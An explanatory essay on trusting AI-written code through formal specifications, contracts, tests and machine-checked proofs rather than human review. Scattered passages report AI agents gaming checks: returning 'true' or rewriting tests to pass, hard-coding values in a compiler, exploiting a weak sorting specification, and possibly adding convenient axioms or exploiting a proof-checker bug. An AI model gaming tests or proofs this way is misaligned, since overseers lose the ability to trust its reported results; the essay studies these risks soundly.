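# Understanding AI-built components by their specifications instead of their code

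## What does it mean to know a component only by its specification?

Large computer programs consist of components that each do one job for the rest of the program, such as sorting a list, storing a file or checking a password. A component's implementation is the code, circuit or trained model that does the work. Its interface is the set of inputs, outputs and operations through which the rest of the system uses it. It may also have a specification, which states what the component must do, either in ordinary prose or in a formal language exact enough that a machine can check code against the specification. A programmer who calls a sorting routine from a library usually knows the interface and roughly knows the specification, but has almost never read the implementation.

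Some researchers would take that habit much further. As AI systems produce more code, people would write or approve specifications, machines would write the implementations and check them, and nobody would need to read the result. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) imagine a future in which people write specifications instead of programs. In what they call "vericoding", a language model receives a formal specification and returns code with a proof that the code meets it. How far to trust this arrangement depends on what a reader can learn from a specification, and computer scientists worked out most of that for human programmers between 1969 and 1992.

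### Hiding decisions inside modules

The classic argument for not looking inside a component is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). Its test case is a small indexing program that reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. In the conventional division, the modules followed the steps of a flowchart (input, rotation, alphabetizing, output) and worked directly on shared tables in memory. In the unconventional division, each module hid a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module depended on how characters were stored in memory, and any other module had to call a function to get, for example, the third letter of the second word of line ten.

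Parnas then considered what happens if the designers stop packing characters four to a machine word. Under the flowchart division every module has to change, and under the other only line storage does. Parnas called the principle behind the second division information hiding, and wanted each interface to reveal as little as possible about how its module works. Parnas also claimed that this makes a system easier to understand, but the evidence is thin. Parnas judged that one could understand the flowchart version only as a whole and that this was not true of the other, and called the judgment subjective.

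A specification can be too strict as well as too loose, so whoever writes one should leave some things open on purpose. Parnas's own interface for the rotation module fixed the order of the rotations, which he classed as a design error. The rest of the program didn't need that order, and fixing it ruled out some good implementations, such as one that produced the rotations already alphabetized and left the alphabetizer with nothing to do. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, described the same balance in defining programming languages, whose axioms should be strong enough for programmers to rely on yet weak enough to permit many efficient implementations.

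Parnas hid the inside of a module from the people working on the other modules, but whoever wrote it could still explain it. Under the present proposal, an AI system writes the module and no one reads the code, so no person can explain how it works.

### What a contract promises

Information hiding is advice to keep interfaces small, but it does not settle how to state what a component does. Hoare had given an exact way to do this in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), three years before Parnas, by pairing a condition that holds before the code runs with one that holds afterwards.

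Hoare's example is division by repeated subtraction. Given whole numbers x and y, the program subtracts y from x until what remains is less than y, and counts the subtractions. Hoare proved that at the end x = r + y × q and r < y, where q is the count and r the remainder. Someone who knows those two facts can use the routine without knowing that it subtracts. Hoare noted that a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. Long division, for example, gives the same guarantee and is much faster.

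The guarantee has a hole in it, which Hoare pointed out: it covers only runs that finish. If y is 0 the subtraction goes on for ever, and the theorem remains true, because the program never arrives at the end where its result could be wrong. A modern definition usually closes the hole by demanding termination as well. A contract then consists of a precondition P, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition Q, which the component must guarantee in return. Write I(x) for the output of an implementation I on the input x. The implementation meets the contract if

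*for every input x: if P(x) holds, then I finishes on x and Q(x, I(x)) holds.*

The contract places no requirements on the code when P is false. For division, P would be "y is greater than 0", and a routine that crashed or returned nonsense for y = 0 would still meet the contract. The definition also refers to I only through its outputs. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) adopts the same view, treating a specification as a proposition about input and output alone, independent of any implementation. The contract therefore doesn't cover how long the code takes, how much memory it uses or whether it also sends a copy of x to a third party, unless someone adds those requirements.

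Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned these conditions into a working method for the programming language Eiffel. He gives the example of a Paris courier who must deliver a package within four hours if the customer pays 100 francs and the package weighs at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier has no obligation. Software contracts similarly show where a bug is. When a precondition fails, the bug is in the calling code, and when a postcondition fails, it is in the routine. By 1992, the Eiffel tools could also print a "short" form of any class (a bundle of data and routines), which kept the contracts and left out the code. Eiffel's library documentation was produced from these short forms.

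Meyer's rule for substitutes also applies to code that an AI system rewrites. The new version may accept more inputs than the old one and guarantee more about the results, but it may not demand more or guarantee less. Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule protects callers less than its name suggests. It bars a routine from requiring anything of its caller beyond the stated precondition, but it doesn't limit what the routine may do besides fulfilling the postcondition.

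### Sorting, and two ways of being wrong

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and their postcondition is that the output is in increasing order. A program can meet this postcondition without sorting anything. One that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets it, and so does one that always returns an empty list, since an empty list has no two items out of order.

The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. (Without the last phrase, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.) This is the textbook definition. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* defines a correct sorting algorithm as a function whose output is sorted and is a permutation of its input. For a list of plain numbers, the repaired postcondition allows exactly one output for each input, but any method of producing it. Henglein (2008), in *What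 is a sorting function?*, also defines sorting by input and output, without regard to how much computation it takes, so an algorithm that takes a century to sort a long list is as correct as one that takes a millisecond. For records, more than one output can be acceptable. If two employees have the same age, a sort by age may put either of them first, and a caller who wants to keep their original order has to ask for a "stable" sort.

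The empty-list program had conformance, meaning that it did what its specification, the first postcondition, required. But the specification lacked faithfulness, meaning that it did not match what the person wanted. A specification is weak if it also accepts implementations the person would reject. A machine can in principle settle conformance by proof because the implementation and the specification are both formal texts, but it cannot settle faithfulness this way because the person's intention is not a formal text.

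Bursuc and colleagues gave language models a specification from an existing benchmark for a routine that should sort a list and remove duplicates. It required the output to be in order. It also required, for every number x, that x is in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output satisfies this plausible-looking condition, because x is never in it and never occurs in it once, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x. A model returned the empty list with a proof, and the proof checker (a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid) correctly accepted it. Splitting the condition in two would have helped: x is in the output exactly when it is in the input, and nothing in the output occurs twice.

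Sometimes a person's request is ambiguous before anyone writes a specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. Each reading has a clear and checkable specification, but code that conforms to one is wrong for a person who meant the other. Lahiri concludes that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct.

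A specification can also err by rejecting good code. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI models turn programming problems into formal specifications, records both errors. On a problem that asked for the best possible rectangle, one model required only a valid rectangle, so worse answers would pass. On another problem, a model wrote such a convoluted condition that correct answers failed it. An over-strict specification is easier to notice, because good code fails it and someone has to find out why. A weak one may go unnoticed, and the paper warns that it could let incorrect code through formal verification.

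### From types to whole languages

Specifications vary widely in how much effort they take to write. Lahiri orders the checkable kinds from partial to complete, starting with tests and ending with domain-specific languages, which are small notations for one kind of task. Types, which state what sort of data goes in and comes out, take even less effort. The table applies each form to sorting.

| Form | What it would look like for sorting | How a machine checks it | What it leaves open |
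|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Takes a list of integers, returns a list of integers | The compiler inspects the code | Nearly everything; returning the input unchanged is allowed |
| Tests | 3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3 | It runs the code on the listed inputs | Every input not on the list |
| Code contract | An executable condition: output in order, same items | It evaluates the condition each time the code runs | Inputs that have not yet come up |
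| Logical contract | The same condition, for all possible lists | A program verifier looks for a proof before the code runs | Whatever the condition omits, such as speed |
| Domain-specific language | "Order by surname, then by age" | A verified compiler generates the code from the line | Whatever the notation cannot express |

Every row also leaves open whether the specification is faithful. More rigorous checking does not settle this, and it may hurt if a proof makes people less inclined to look.

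These forms overlap. Most type systems can express little more than the first row, but in some languages a type can be the full specification, requiring that a routine return a list along with proofs that it is ordered and is a permutation of the input. The same contract can also be used for both testing and proof. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains that contracts in the Ada programming language are primarily for checking while the program runs, but are equally suited to formal verification. For domain-specific languages, Lahiri gives the example of 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a notation for data formats, and a compiler turns that notation into parsers, the code that reads incoming data. It has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats. The specification is in effect the program, so there is no separate implementation to leave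 unread, but the notation covers little besides data formats.

Prose is absent from the table because no machine can check code against it exactly. It is still where nearly every specification begins.

### One component in two files

SPARK, a subset of Ada for high-reliability software, shows what reading only the specification might be like. Each SPARK component has an interface file and a body file. The interface file holds the public declarations and contracts, which IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) label the "what", and the body file holds the code. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*, a tool named GNATprove assumes a routine's contract when it analyses the callers, and verifies the contract when it analyses the body. This is a checked form of information hiding, because a caller's proof depends only on the body meeting its contract, not on how it does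 so.

The programming blog mmapped.blog tried this on AI-written code. Under guidance, the AI model Claude took about an hour to write and prove a routine for fast exponentiation, which raises a number to a power by repeated squaring, so the number of multiplications grows only with the logarithm of the exponent. In one version, the interface file defines a slow function, Power, in which anything to the power 0 is 1, and otherwise the answer is the base times Power with an exponent one smaller. The contract requires the fast routine to give the same result as Power. A simple program used this way to specify a faster and more obscure one is called a reference implementation. The body of the fast routine contains a loop, assertions to guide the prover and a supporting lemma about even exponents. The interface made up about a quarter of the code. The blogger would read only the interface and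 approve the rest after a quick glance to make sure the AI had not cheated.

Even this short interface must be read carefully. Its numbers wrap around at 2^64, so the proved result of raising 2 to the power 64 is 0, and only the line that declares the number type shows this. A comment says the number of multiplications is logarithmic in the exponent, but the prover ignores comments and, as the blogger notes, SPARK contracts cannot express running time. A body that multiplied once for every unit of the exponent would therefore also pass.

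The quick glance is also useful because GNATprove does not require contracts by default, and the software process in NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation* lets programmers turn off proof for a particular body, though they must then revisit earlier steps that relied on the proof. A tidy interface file is therefore no evidence that anyone proved the code behind it. A reader who does not read the body needs to see the prover's report and know what the prover skipped.

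### Three versions of the proposal

In the most ambitious version, people never read the implementation. Bursuc and colleagues describe a future with specifications but no hand-written programs, which suggests this version, and Lahiri writes that where people never inspect the code, specifications become the primary interface between human intent and machine behaviour. In a more cautious version, people read the implementation only when something fails. In the most conservative, they read it for chosen components, such as those that handle passwords or money or those whose proof someone switched off, and rely on specifications for the rest.

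A policy of never reading the code relies most heavily on the specification. It requires a trustworthy way to show that the code conforms to the specification for all inputs, and people who can tell from the specification alone what it would accept. The specification must also stay easier to read than the code as the component grows, or the policy saves no effort. Any behaviour that the specification does not mention must be harmless. If a component fails any of these conditions, the policy does not work for that component.

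People who read a component's code only when it fails can tolerate weaker specifications, provided that failures are noticeable and the damage can be undone. Users will notice within minutes if a sorting routine returns empty lists, but one that leaks its input may run for years before anyone notices. This version also assumes that someone who has never seen the code can understand it when it breaks. Meyer's rule about blame only helps them find the right component to read.

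If people read only some components, the hard part becomes choosing which ones. The obvious way to choose is by how much harm a failure would do, but the components whose failure would do the most harm may not have good specifications. A sorting function's contract fits in two lines, but Lahiri asks what a postcondition would even mean for a machine learning pipeline, or for code that responds to events arriving at unpredictable times, and leaves the question open.

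## Why might people stop reading the code?

AI systems can write code far faster than people can read it. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that gets over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, was the only engineer supervising. About 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, writing 1,300 lines a minute at their peak.

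### What it would cost to read everything

People find fewer defects when they read code too fast. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes ten months at Cisco in which 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product, in about 2,500 reviews. It recommends reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, 535,496 lines take about 1,340 hours, or 33 weeks of 40 hours. Keeping up with the peak writing speed would have taken 195 people reading at once.

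Those 33 weeks are an underestimate. The Cisco article advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, so nobody could review for 40 hours a week, and the translation added about a million lines of Rust, nearly twice the length of the original. Careful reading also misses many defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) studied developers reviewing their own programs and found that a rate of 200 lines an hour or less caught somewhat more than half of the defects. These figures are only a rough guide, because they all come from human-written code and the Cisco analysis was done by the maker of the review software Cisco used. But reading Bun twice as fast would still take four months.

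Three people could still have read all 535,496 lines in 11 weeks, much less time than the roughly one year that Sumner estimates three engineers would have needed to translate Bun by hand. But reading everything would have stretched an 11-day project to about three months.

Sumner read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig and relied on AI reviewers and tests for the rest. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong, and Bun's existing test suite made over a million checks. Every test passed before Sumner merged the new code. Eight weeks later, the team knew of 19 things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. One came from an assertion, a line that checks an assumption while the program runs. In Zig, the code inside the assertion always runs. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that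 the compiler removes from release builds, along with a necessary step inside it. The two lines look almost the same, so a human reader could easily have missed the difference too.

Most companies have no such test suite, yet human review is declining in at least one of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests (proposed changes to the code) as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share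 that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. That is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues caution that reversals miss many defects and don't show whether the code is getting harder to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, with an unusually generous AI budget. The company mostly had AI systems check the work of other AI systems, and an AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the AI that wrote the code. Nobody there replaced human reading with specifications and proofs.

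### The argument for proofs

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues for replacing human review with proof. Software teams rarely prove their code correct, because for most systems the proofs have cost more than the bugs they would prevent. Language models are becoming good at writing proofs, which could make proving code worth the cost. It doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Once proofs are cheap, the hard part is deciding which properties to prove, so people should put their effort into the specification. Kleppmann concludes that they could then ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

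I find the step about the proof checker the strongest.

A model may need many attempts to find a proof, but checking one is mechanical, so the proof is just as good if it comes from an unreliable source. A favourable review from an unreliable AI reviewer is worth much less.

De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, reaches the same conclusion by criticizing the alternatives. De Moura created Lean, a programming language and system for writing and checking proofs, and so has a stake in the answer. De Moura argues that review is failing because people stop reading carefully once AI code is good enough most of the time. The paper cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote about accepting all of an AI's changes without reading them, though Karpathy later described a more cautious routine for code that matters. Review was also unreliable before AI. For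 two years, reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL security library that exposed the private communications of millions of users.

A program can pass its tests without being correct. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks and that contains hard-coded values to satisfy its tests. Someone who tampered with an AI system could also study the tests and plant bugs that get past them. A proof covers every input, and the specification defines what counts as correct independently of the AI that wrote the code.

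The next step is to make the part people have to trust very small. Lean's proof checker, the "kernel", has only a few thousand lines, and no one needs to trust the AI that found the proof. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that people can also export Lean proofs to other checkers, two of which have themselves been verified. Engineers would then spend their time on specifications. When a specification is hard to write, de Moura suggests that a person and an AI write a reference implementation together, and that the AI then write a fast version and prove the two equivalent.

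De Moura's main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. With little guidance, Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input smaller than about a gigabyte. On its own, this theorem is a weak specification. It doesn't show that the compressor makes anything smaller, because a pair of routines that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. As evidence that the new version behaves like the old one, de Moura notes that it passed the library's existing tests.

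Both arguments assume that a specification is easier to get right than the code. Kleppmann admits that specifications take expertise to read and write, and that meaning may get lost when AI translates between them and ordinary language, but he considers this risk manageable. De Moura says only that writing a specification is easier than writing an optimised implementation. Neither offers measurements. The assumption is plausible for compression, where "give back what I put in" captures most of what users want, but less so for a product whose requirements nobody has fully worked out, since programmers often discover what a program should do while writing it.

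### Compilers and cryptography

People have left code unread before, on a very large scale. Backus writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that before 1954 programmers wrote almost everything in machine language or in assembly language, which is close to it. His team at IBM built a compiler that let programmers write in a more readable language, FORTRAN, and produced the machine instructions for them. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in 47 FORTRAN statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. The first result was wrong. The programmer found the mistake by studying the output, without inspecting the computer's memory, and corrected one FORTRAN statement.

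The forum thread *Anecdotal Fortran... :-)* quotes Backus as saying that the compiler often astonished the team that built it by rearranging calculations in ways they would not have thought of. Beforehand, Backus had worried about speed, because programmers might reject the system if its code ran only half as fast as theirs.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that language models don't deserve the trust we give compilers, because a compiler preserves a program's meaning and a language model may not. The security firm asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python. All three gave the obvious translation. But C integers have a maximum value, and C leaves open what happens beyond it, while Python integers can grow without limit. The example is weaker than it looks, because if C allows any behaviour beyond the maximum,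 a larger number is acceptable too. The translation is wrong only if the original programmer relied on what a particular compiler did, and as Trail of Bits acknowledges, no translator could know that from the code.

People trust compilers even though all the major ones have bugs, as Eline (2026) notes in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*. When someone reports a bug, the developers can find the faulty code, fix it and add a test so that it doesn't come back. Nobody can do this with a language model, because nobody can tell which of its internal numbers caused a mistake. Eline also notes that proof improves compilers, since the testing tool Csmith found many bugs in the optimisers of ordinary C compilers but none in the proven optimiser of CompCert.

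Kleppmann's proposal largely avoids these objections because a checker examines each piece of code, so the language model doesn't have to be reliable. But a specification may determine very little of what the code does. A C program determines nearly everything that the machine code will compute, so someone who has read the C hasn't missed much. The FORTRAN programmer could find the mistake because it was in the 47 statements, but a mistake that the specification doesn't cover exists only in the unread code.

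Cryptography offers a closer precedent, in which people do rely on a short specification and a proof. Secure web connections use arithmetic on numbers of around 256 bits, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime p. Processors usually handle at most 64 bits at a time, so experts used to write fast routines by hand for each prime and each type of processor. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, built a generator, Fiat Cryptography (usually Fiat-Crypto), that produces such routines with proofs. The specification for addition fits on one line:

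*for all x and y: add(x, y) = (x + y) mod p.*

Hand-written routines had a poor record. In slides about the project, Erbsen and colleagues reproduce an exchange about OpenSSL. Someone reports that "doesn't overflow" comments are wrong and attaches a fix, which is followed by a counterexample to the fix. Fiat-Crypto instead starts from general templates for the fast methods. Erbsen and colleagues proved each template correct once, for all the primes and word sizes it covers. A compiler, whose steps they also proved correct, then fills in a particular prime and removes everything the finished routine doesn't need.

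The output is hard to follow. For the prime 2^127 − 1, the code splits each number into three pieces that start at bits 0, 43 and 85. To multiply s by t, it computes the lowest piece of the answer as

*s₀t₀ + 2s₁t₂ + 2s₂t₁.*

The 2s are there because s₁ starts at bit 43 and t₂ at bit 85, so their product counts in units of 2^128. That is twice 2^127, and 2^127 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime. Someone who uses the routine can ignore all this and read the one-line specification. They still have to trust the proof checker, a simple program that prints the result as C, and an ordinary C compiler. Google's cryptography library adopted the code, and by 2020 about half of the secure connections that web browsers opened worldwide used it.

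Both precedents had advantages that AI-written components may lack. The rules of remainder arithmetic never change and those of C change slowly, so it was worth spending years getting one generator right. Erbsen and colleagues recommend their approach for work that applies the same finicky transformations to many different settings. De Moura's candidates for early verification, such as cryptography, compression, parsers and databases, also have fairly stable specifications. But a company's billing rules may change every few months, and someone has to check the new specification each time.

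Wide use helped too, because a compiler with millions of users gets its bugs reported. Bun has that advantage, but a new component that an AI system wrote for one company does not. Experts could also examine the generator itself, by proof, as with Fiat-Crypto, or through decades of testing and repair, but they can't examine a language model in that way. A checked proof of each component makes up for this, and arguably gives more assurance than most compilers do, since most come with no proof. Without such a proof, the comparison with compilers gives little support for leaving AI-written code unread.

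### Teams that no longer review code

The teams that have gone furthest rely on tests and AI judges. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the security company StrongDM that forbids humans to write or review code. At first the AI agents cheated on narrow tests, for instance by writing a routine that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore began writing "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish and are often kept outside the code. The team runs thousands of these scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and language models help to judge what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user.

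These scenarios are specifications, but the evidence that the software meets them is statistical and depends partly on an AI's judgment. A high score is weak evidence that the software has no rare failures or can withstand an attack no scenario includes, which matters for a security product. McCarthy gives no defect rates. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) found the rule against human review the most interesting and asked how it could be sensible when language models are so prone to inhuman mistakes.

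*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any by hand. People could review changes but did not have to. At 400 lines an hour, reading it all once would have taken 2,500 hours, almost all the working time of the three engineers who started the project. Instead, the team enforced rules about the boundaries between components. For example, agents had to check the form of any data entering a component but could choose how. Automatic checks controlled which parts of the program could depend on which others. This is close to Parnas's information hiding, though the rules mostly concern how the program fits together, not whether each part gives the right answers.

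The unread code still needed upkeep, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" until they gave that job to agents as well. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how coherent the design of such a system will remain over years. Even so, people on the team no longer review any code, according to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), which summarises a later talk by Lopopolo.

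Some people insist on reading the code because they don't trust the available checks. Trail of Bits advises treating AI output like the work of a junior developer who is new to the code, and describes a case in which Claude tried to fix a crash in one of the firm's tools. Claude's change stopped the crash but also stopped the tool from producing output. The existing tests failed, so they would have caught the error without anyone reading the code. But it took a person who knew the tool to discover that the function Claude rewrote had contained no bug. The problem came from two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. Trail of Bits doesn't object to unread code in principle, but it wants tools that can prove a change preserves the intended behaviour, and ready-made verified components, before developers stop reviewing.

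Others object on grounds of responsibility. GitHub's *The executive's guide* quotes an engineer who feels personally responsible for cleaning up what an AI agent writes, and it calls tests necessary but not sufficient. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules upset the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that regulators are not ready for this. A proof would help a company show that it had taken care, but someone would still have to take responsibility for a bad specification.

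The programmer ezyang (2025) sees human review mainly as a way to tell colleagues how new code works and what they need to know about the rest of the system to understand it, rather than as a way to catch bugs. In ezyang's view, whoever writes a change should have an AI system fix the mechanical problems before anyone else sees it. Even a perfect proof that the code is correct would not give colleagues that understanding.

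## How can unread code be shown to meet its specification?

People who don't read a component's code need some other evidence that it does what its specification requires. That evidence ranges from a type check that takes a second to a formal proof that used to take a team of experts years. A very small function is enough to show how the kinds differ. It takes a whole number x and returns its absolute value, the number without any minus sign:

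*if x < 0, return −x; otherwise, return x.*

Suppose the contract has no precondition, and the postcondition is "the result is not negative". On most computers the function breaks this contract for exactly one input, −2^31. An ordinary 32-bit integer can hold values from −2^31 (about minus two billion) to 2^31 − 1, so it cannot hold 2^31. When the processor negates −2^31, the answer wraps around to −2^31, and the function returns a negative number.

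### Types, run-time checks and random tests

A type checker confirms, without running the code, that the function takes an integer and returns an integer. This guarantee holds for every input but rules out very little, since a function that returned its input unchanged would also pass.

A contract checked at run time catches the fault only if −2^31 arrives. The program then stops before the bad value can do damage elsewhere. That may be enough for a component that can safely stop, but not for the software in a pacemaker.

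Property-based testing looks for bad inputs in advance. The programmer states a property that should always hold, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. A million inputs picked uniformly at random have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including −2^31. Testing tools often try extreme values on purpose, so a good one would probably catch this fault, but trying extreme values doesn't help find a single bad value in the middle of the range.

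In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent write such tests for over 100 Python packages. The agent worked out the properties from documentation, function names and comments. One bug it found closely resembles the absolute-value fault. A function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from a distribution of only positive numbers sometimes returned a negative one because of rounding errors. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

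A failed test can also mean that the property is wrong. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the agent's 984 bug reports by hand and judged 56% of them valid. In one invalid report, the agent flagged a function for putting Easter on days other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. A passed test can mislead too. The article illustrates the method with a property test for sorting that checks only whether the output is in order, so the empty-list program would pass it.

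### Turning code into a formula

An automatic verifier covers every input without running the code. It follows each path through the function, notes the condition for taking that path, and replaces "the result" in the postcondition with what the path returns. The absolute-value function has two paths. On one, x is less than 0 and the result is −x. On the other, x is at least 0 and the result is x. The contract therefore holds if this formula is true:

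*for every x: if x < 0 then −x ≥ 0, and if x ≥ 0 then x ≥ 0.*

The proof is short for unbounded integers, the kind in mathematics textbooks. The second half is obvious. For the first half, if x < 0, adding −x to both sides gives 0 < −x, so −x is not negative.

Verifiers usually pass this work to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. The verifier gives the solver the opposite of the claim to be proved. Here, that is the statement that some x is below 0 while −x is also below 0, or that some x is both at least 0 and below 0. If the solver establishes that no such x exists, the contract holds for every input.

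For 32-bit integers the formula looks the same, but the minus sign means negation with wrap-around: when a result falls outside the range, the processor adds or subtracts 2^32 to bring it back. Negating −2^31 gives 2^31, which is too large by one, and subtracting 2^32 leaves −2^31. The solver returns −2^31 as a counterexample. The step "add −x to both sides" fails because wrap-around can reverse which side is larger.

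Someone now has to choose a repair. They could add a precondition that x is greater than −2^31, which would make the caller responsible, or use a 64-bit result, which would have room for the right answer. Either way, the contract would still be too weak, because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it. A faithful postcondition would also require the result to be either x or −x.

Loops take more work, because a verifier can't follow every path when it doesn't know how many times the loop will run. It needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Hoare's division by repeated subtraction, for example, starts with q = 0 and r = x, and each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Its invariant is

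*x = r + y × q.*

The invariant x = r + y × q is true at the start, when it amounts to x = x + 0. Each pass preserves it, because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q, so it's still true when the loop ends. The loop ends only when r < y, which is the rest of the postcondition. Programmers used to have to find most invariants themselves. An AI system can now propose them, and nobody has to trust them, because a wrong invariant only makes the verification fail.

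The solver may also fail to give an answer. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that it is very easy to produce a formula that keeps a solver running for hours, with no sign of whether it will ever finish. Regular users develop an intuition for what the solver can handle and write their code accordingly. When the solver succeeds, people are relying on two large programs, the one that turned the code into a formula and the solver itself.

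### Proofs that a small program checks

A proof checker relies on much less code because it doesn't search for anything, so whoever writes the proof must supply every step. For the absolute-value function, one step would cite the rule "if a < b, then a + c < b + c" with a = x, b = 0 and c = −x. The checker confirms that the step matches the rule and accepts the step. The rule is false for 32-bit integers, so the library of proved rules doesn't contain it for them, and the same proof would fail.

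The best-known systems of this kind are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). In both, a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so the checker is a type checker for a very expressive language.

Langley argues that once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, so nobody needs to read the proof. zkSecurity, a firm that checks cryptographic software, gives an example from the virtual machine that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Its specification for the addition instruction is readable. It requires the result to be the sum of two 256-bit numbers and the stack of working values to get one entry shorter. The proof that follows is 20 lines of what the firm's blogger calls cryptic code, whose only purpose is to pass Lean's checker. The blogger can read such proofs to some extent but suspects that the skill is becoming obsolete.

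Langley notes two exceptions. The first is that when the code changes, someone has to repair the proof, so the seL4 project (described below) structured its proofs to be easy to maintain. Langley expects this problem to shrink if an AI system can produce a new proof instead. The second is that a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker use huge amounts of memory.

A machine-checked proof can be trusted only if the checker is correct, and in 2026 Lean's checker was found to have a bug. Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of the same theorem that Lean accepted, short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An AI system under pressure to produce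 a proof might stumble on such a bug and exploit it, so important results are worth checking with another of the programs that accept Lean proofs as well.

### What a proof takes for granted

The checker is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that has to be right before people can rely on a proof about the running system. For the absolute-value function, the trusted base also includes the postcondition, the description of how integers behave, the compiler and the processor. The proof for unbounded integers was valid, so a correct checker would have accepted it. Checking the proof would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the description of integers.

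Larger projects depend on more assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The standard assumptions were that Lean's checker is right, that the design was extracted into Lean correctly, and that the team had translated the official description of the RISC-V processor correctly. SP1's developers also assumed that memory behaves consistently, that certain lookup tables are correct, and that a mechanism for joining separately proved parts works. The review also lists the axioms, which are statements that Lean's checker accepts without proof. Someone has to check these, because an AI system could make any theorem easy to prove by adding a convenient axiom.

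The proof is about a model, a formal description of the code, and this model is often the most doubtful part of the verification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude restate one of the company's tools in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they think it doesn't yet establish whether the original code is correct, because the proofs are about the Lean version.

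Testing can narrow the gap between model and code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, line by line into Lean. The copies imitate C's arithmetic, including how unsigned numbers wrap around past 2^64, so a proof about them would catch a fault like the one in the absolute-value function. Before anyone attempted a proof, the agents compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, around 55 of them about faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The evidence that the copies match the originals still comes from tests, which could miss a difference that appears on only one input in a billion.

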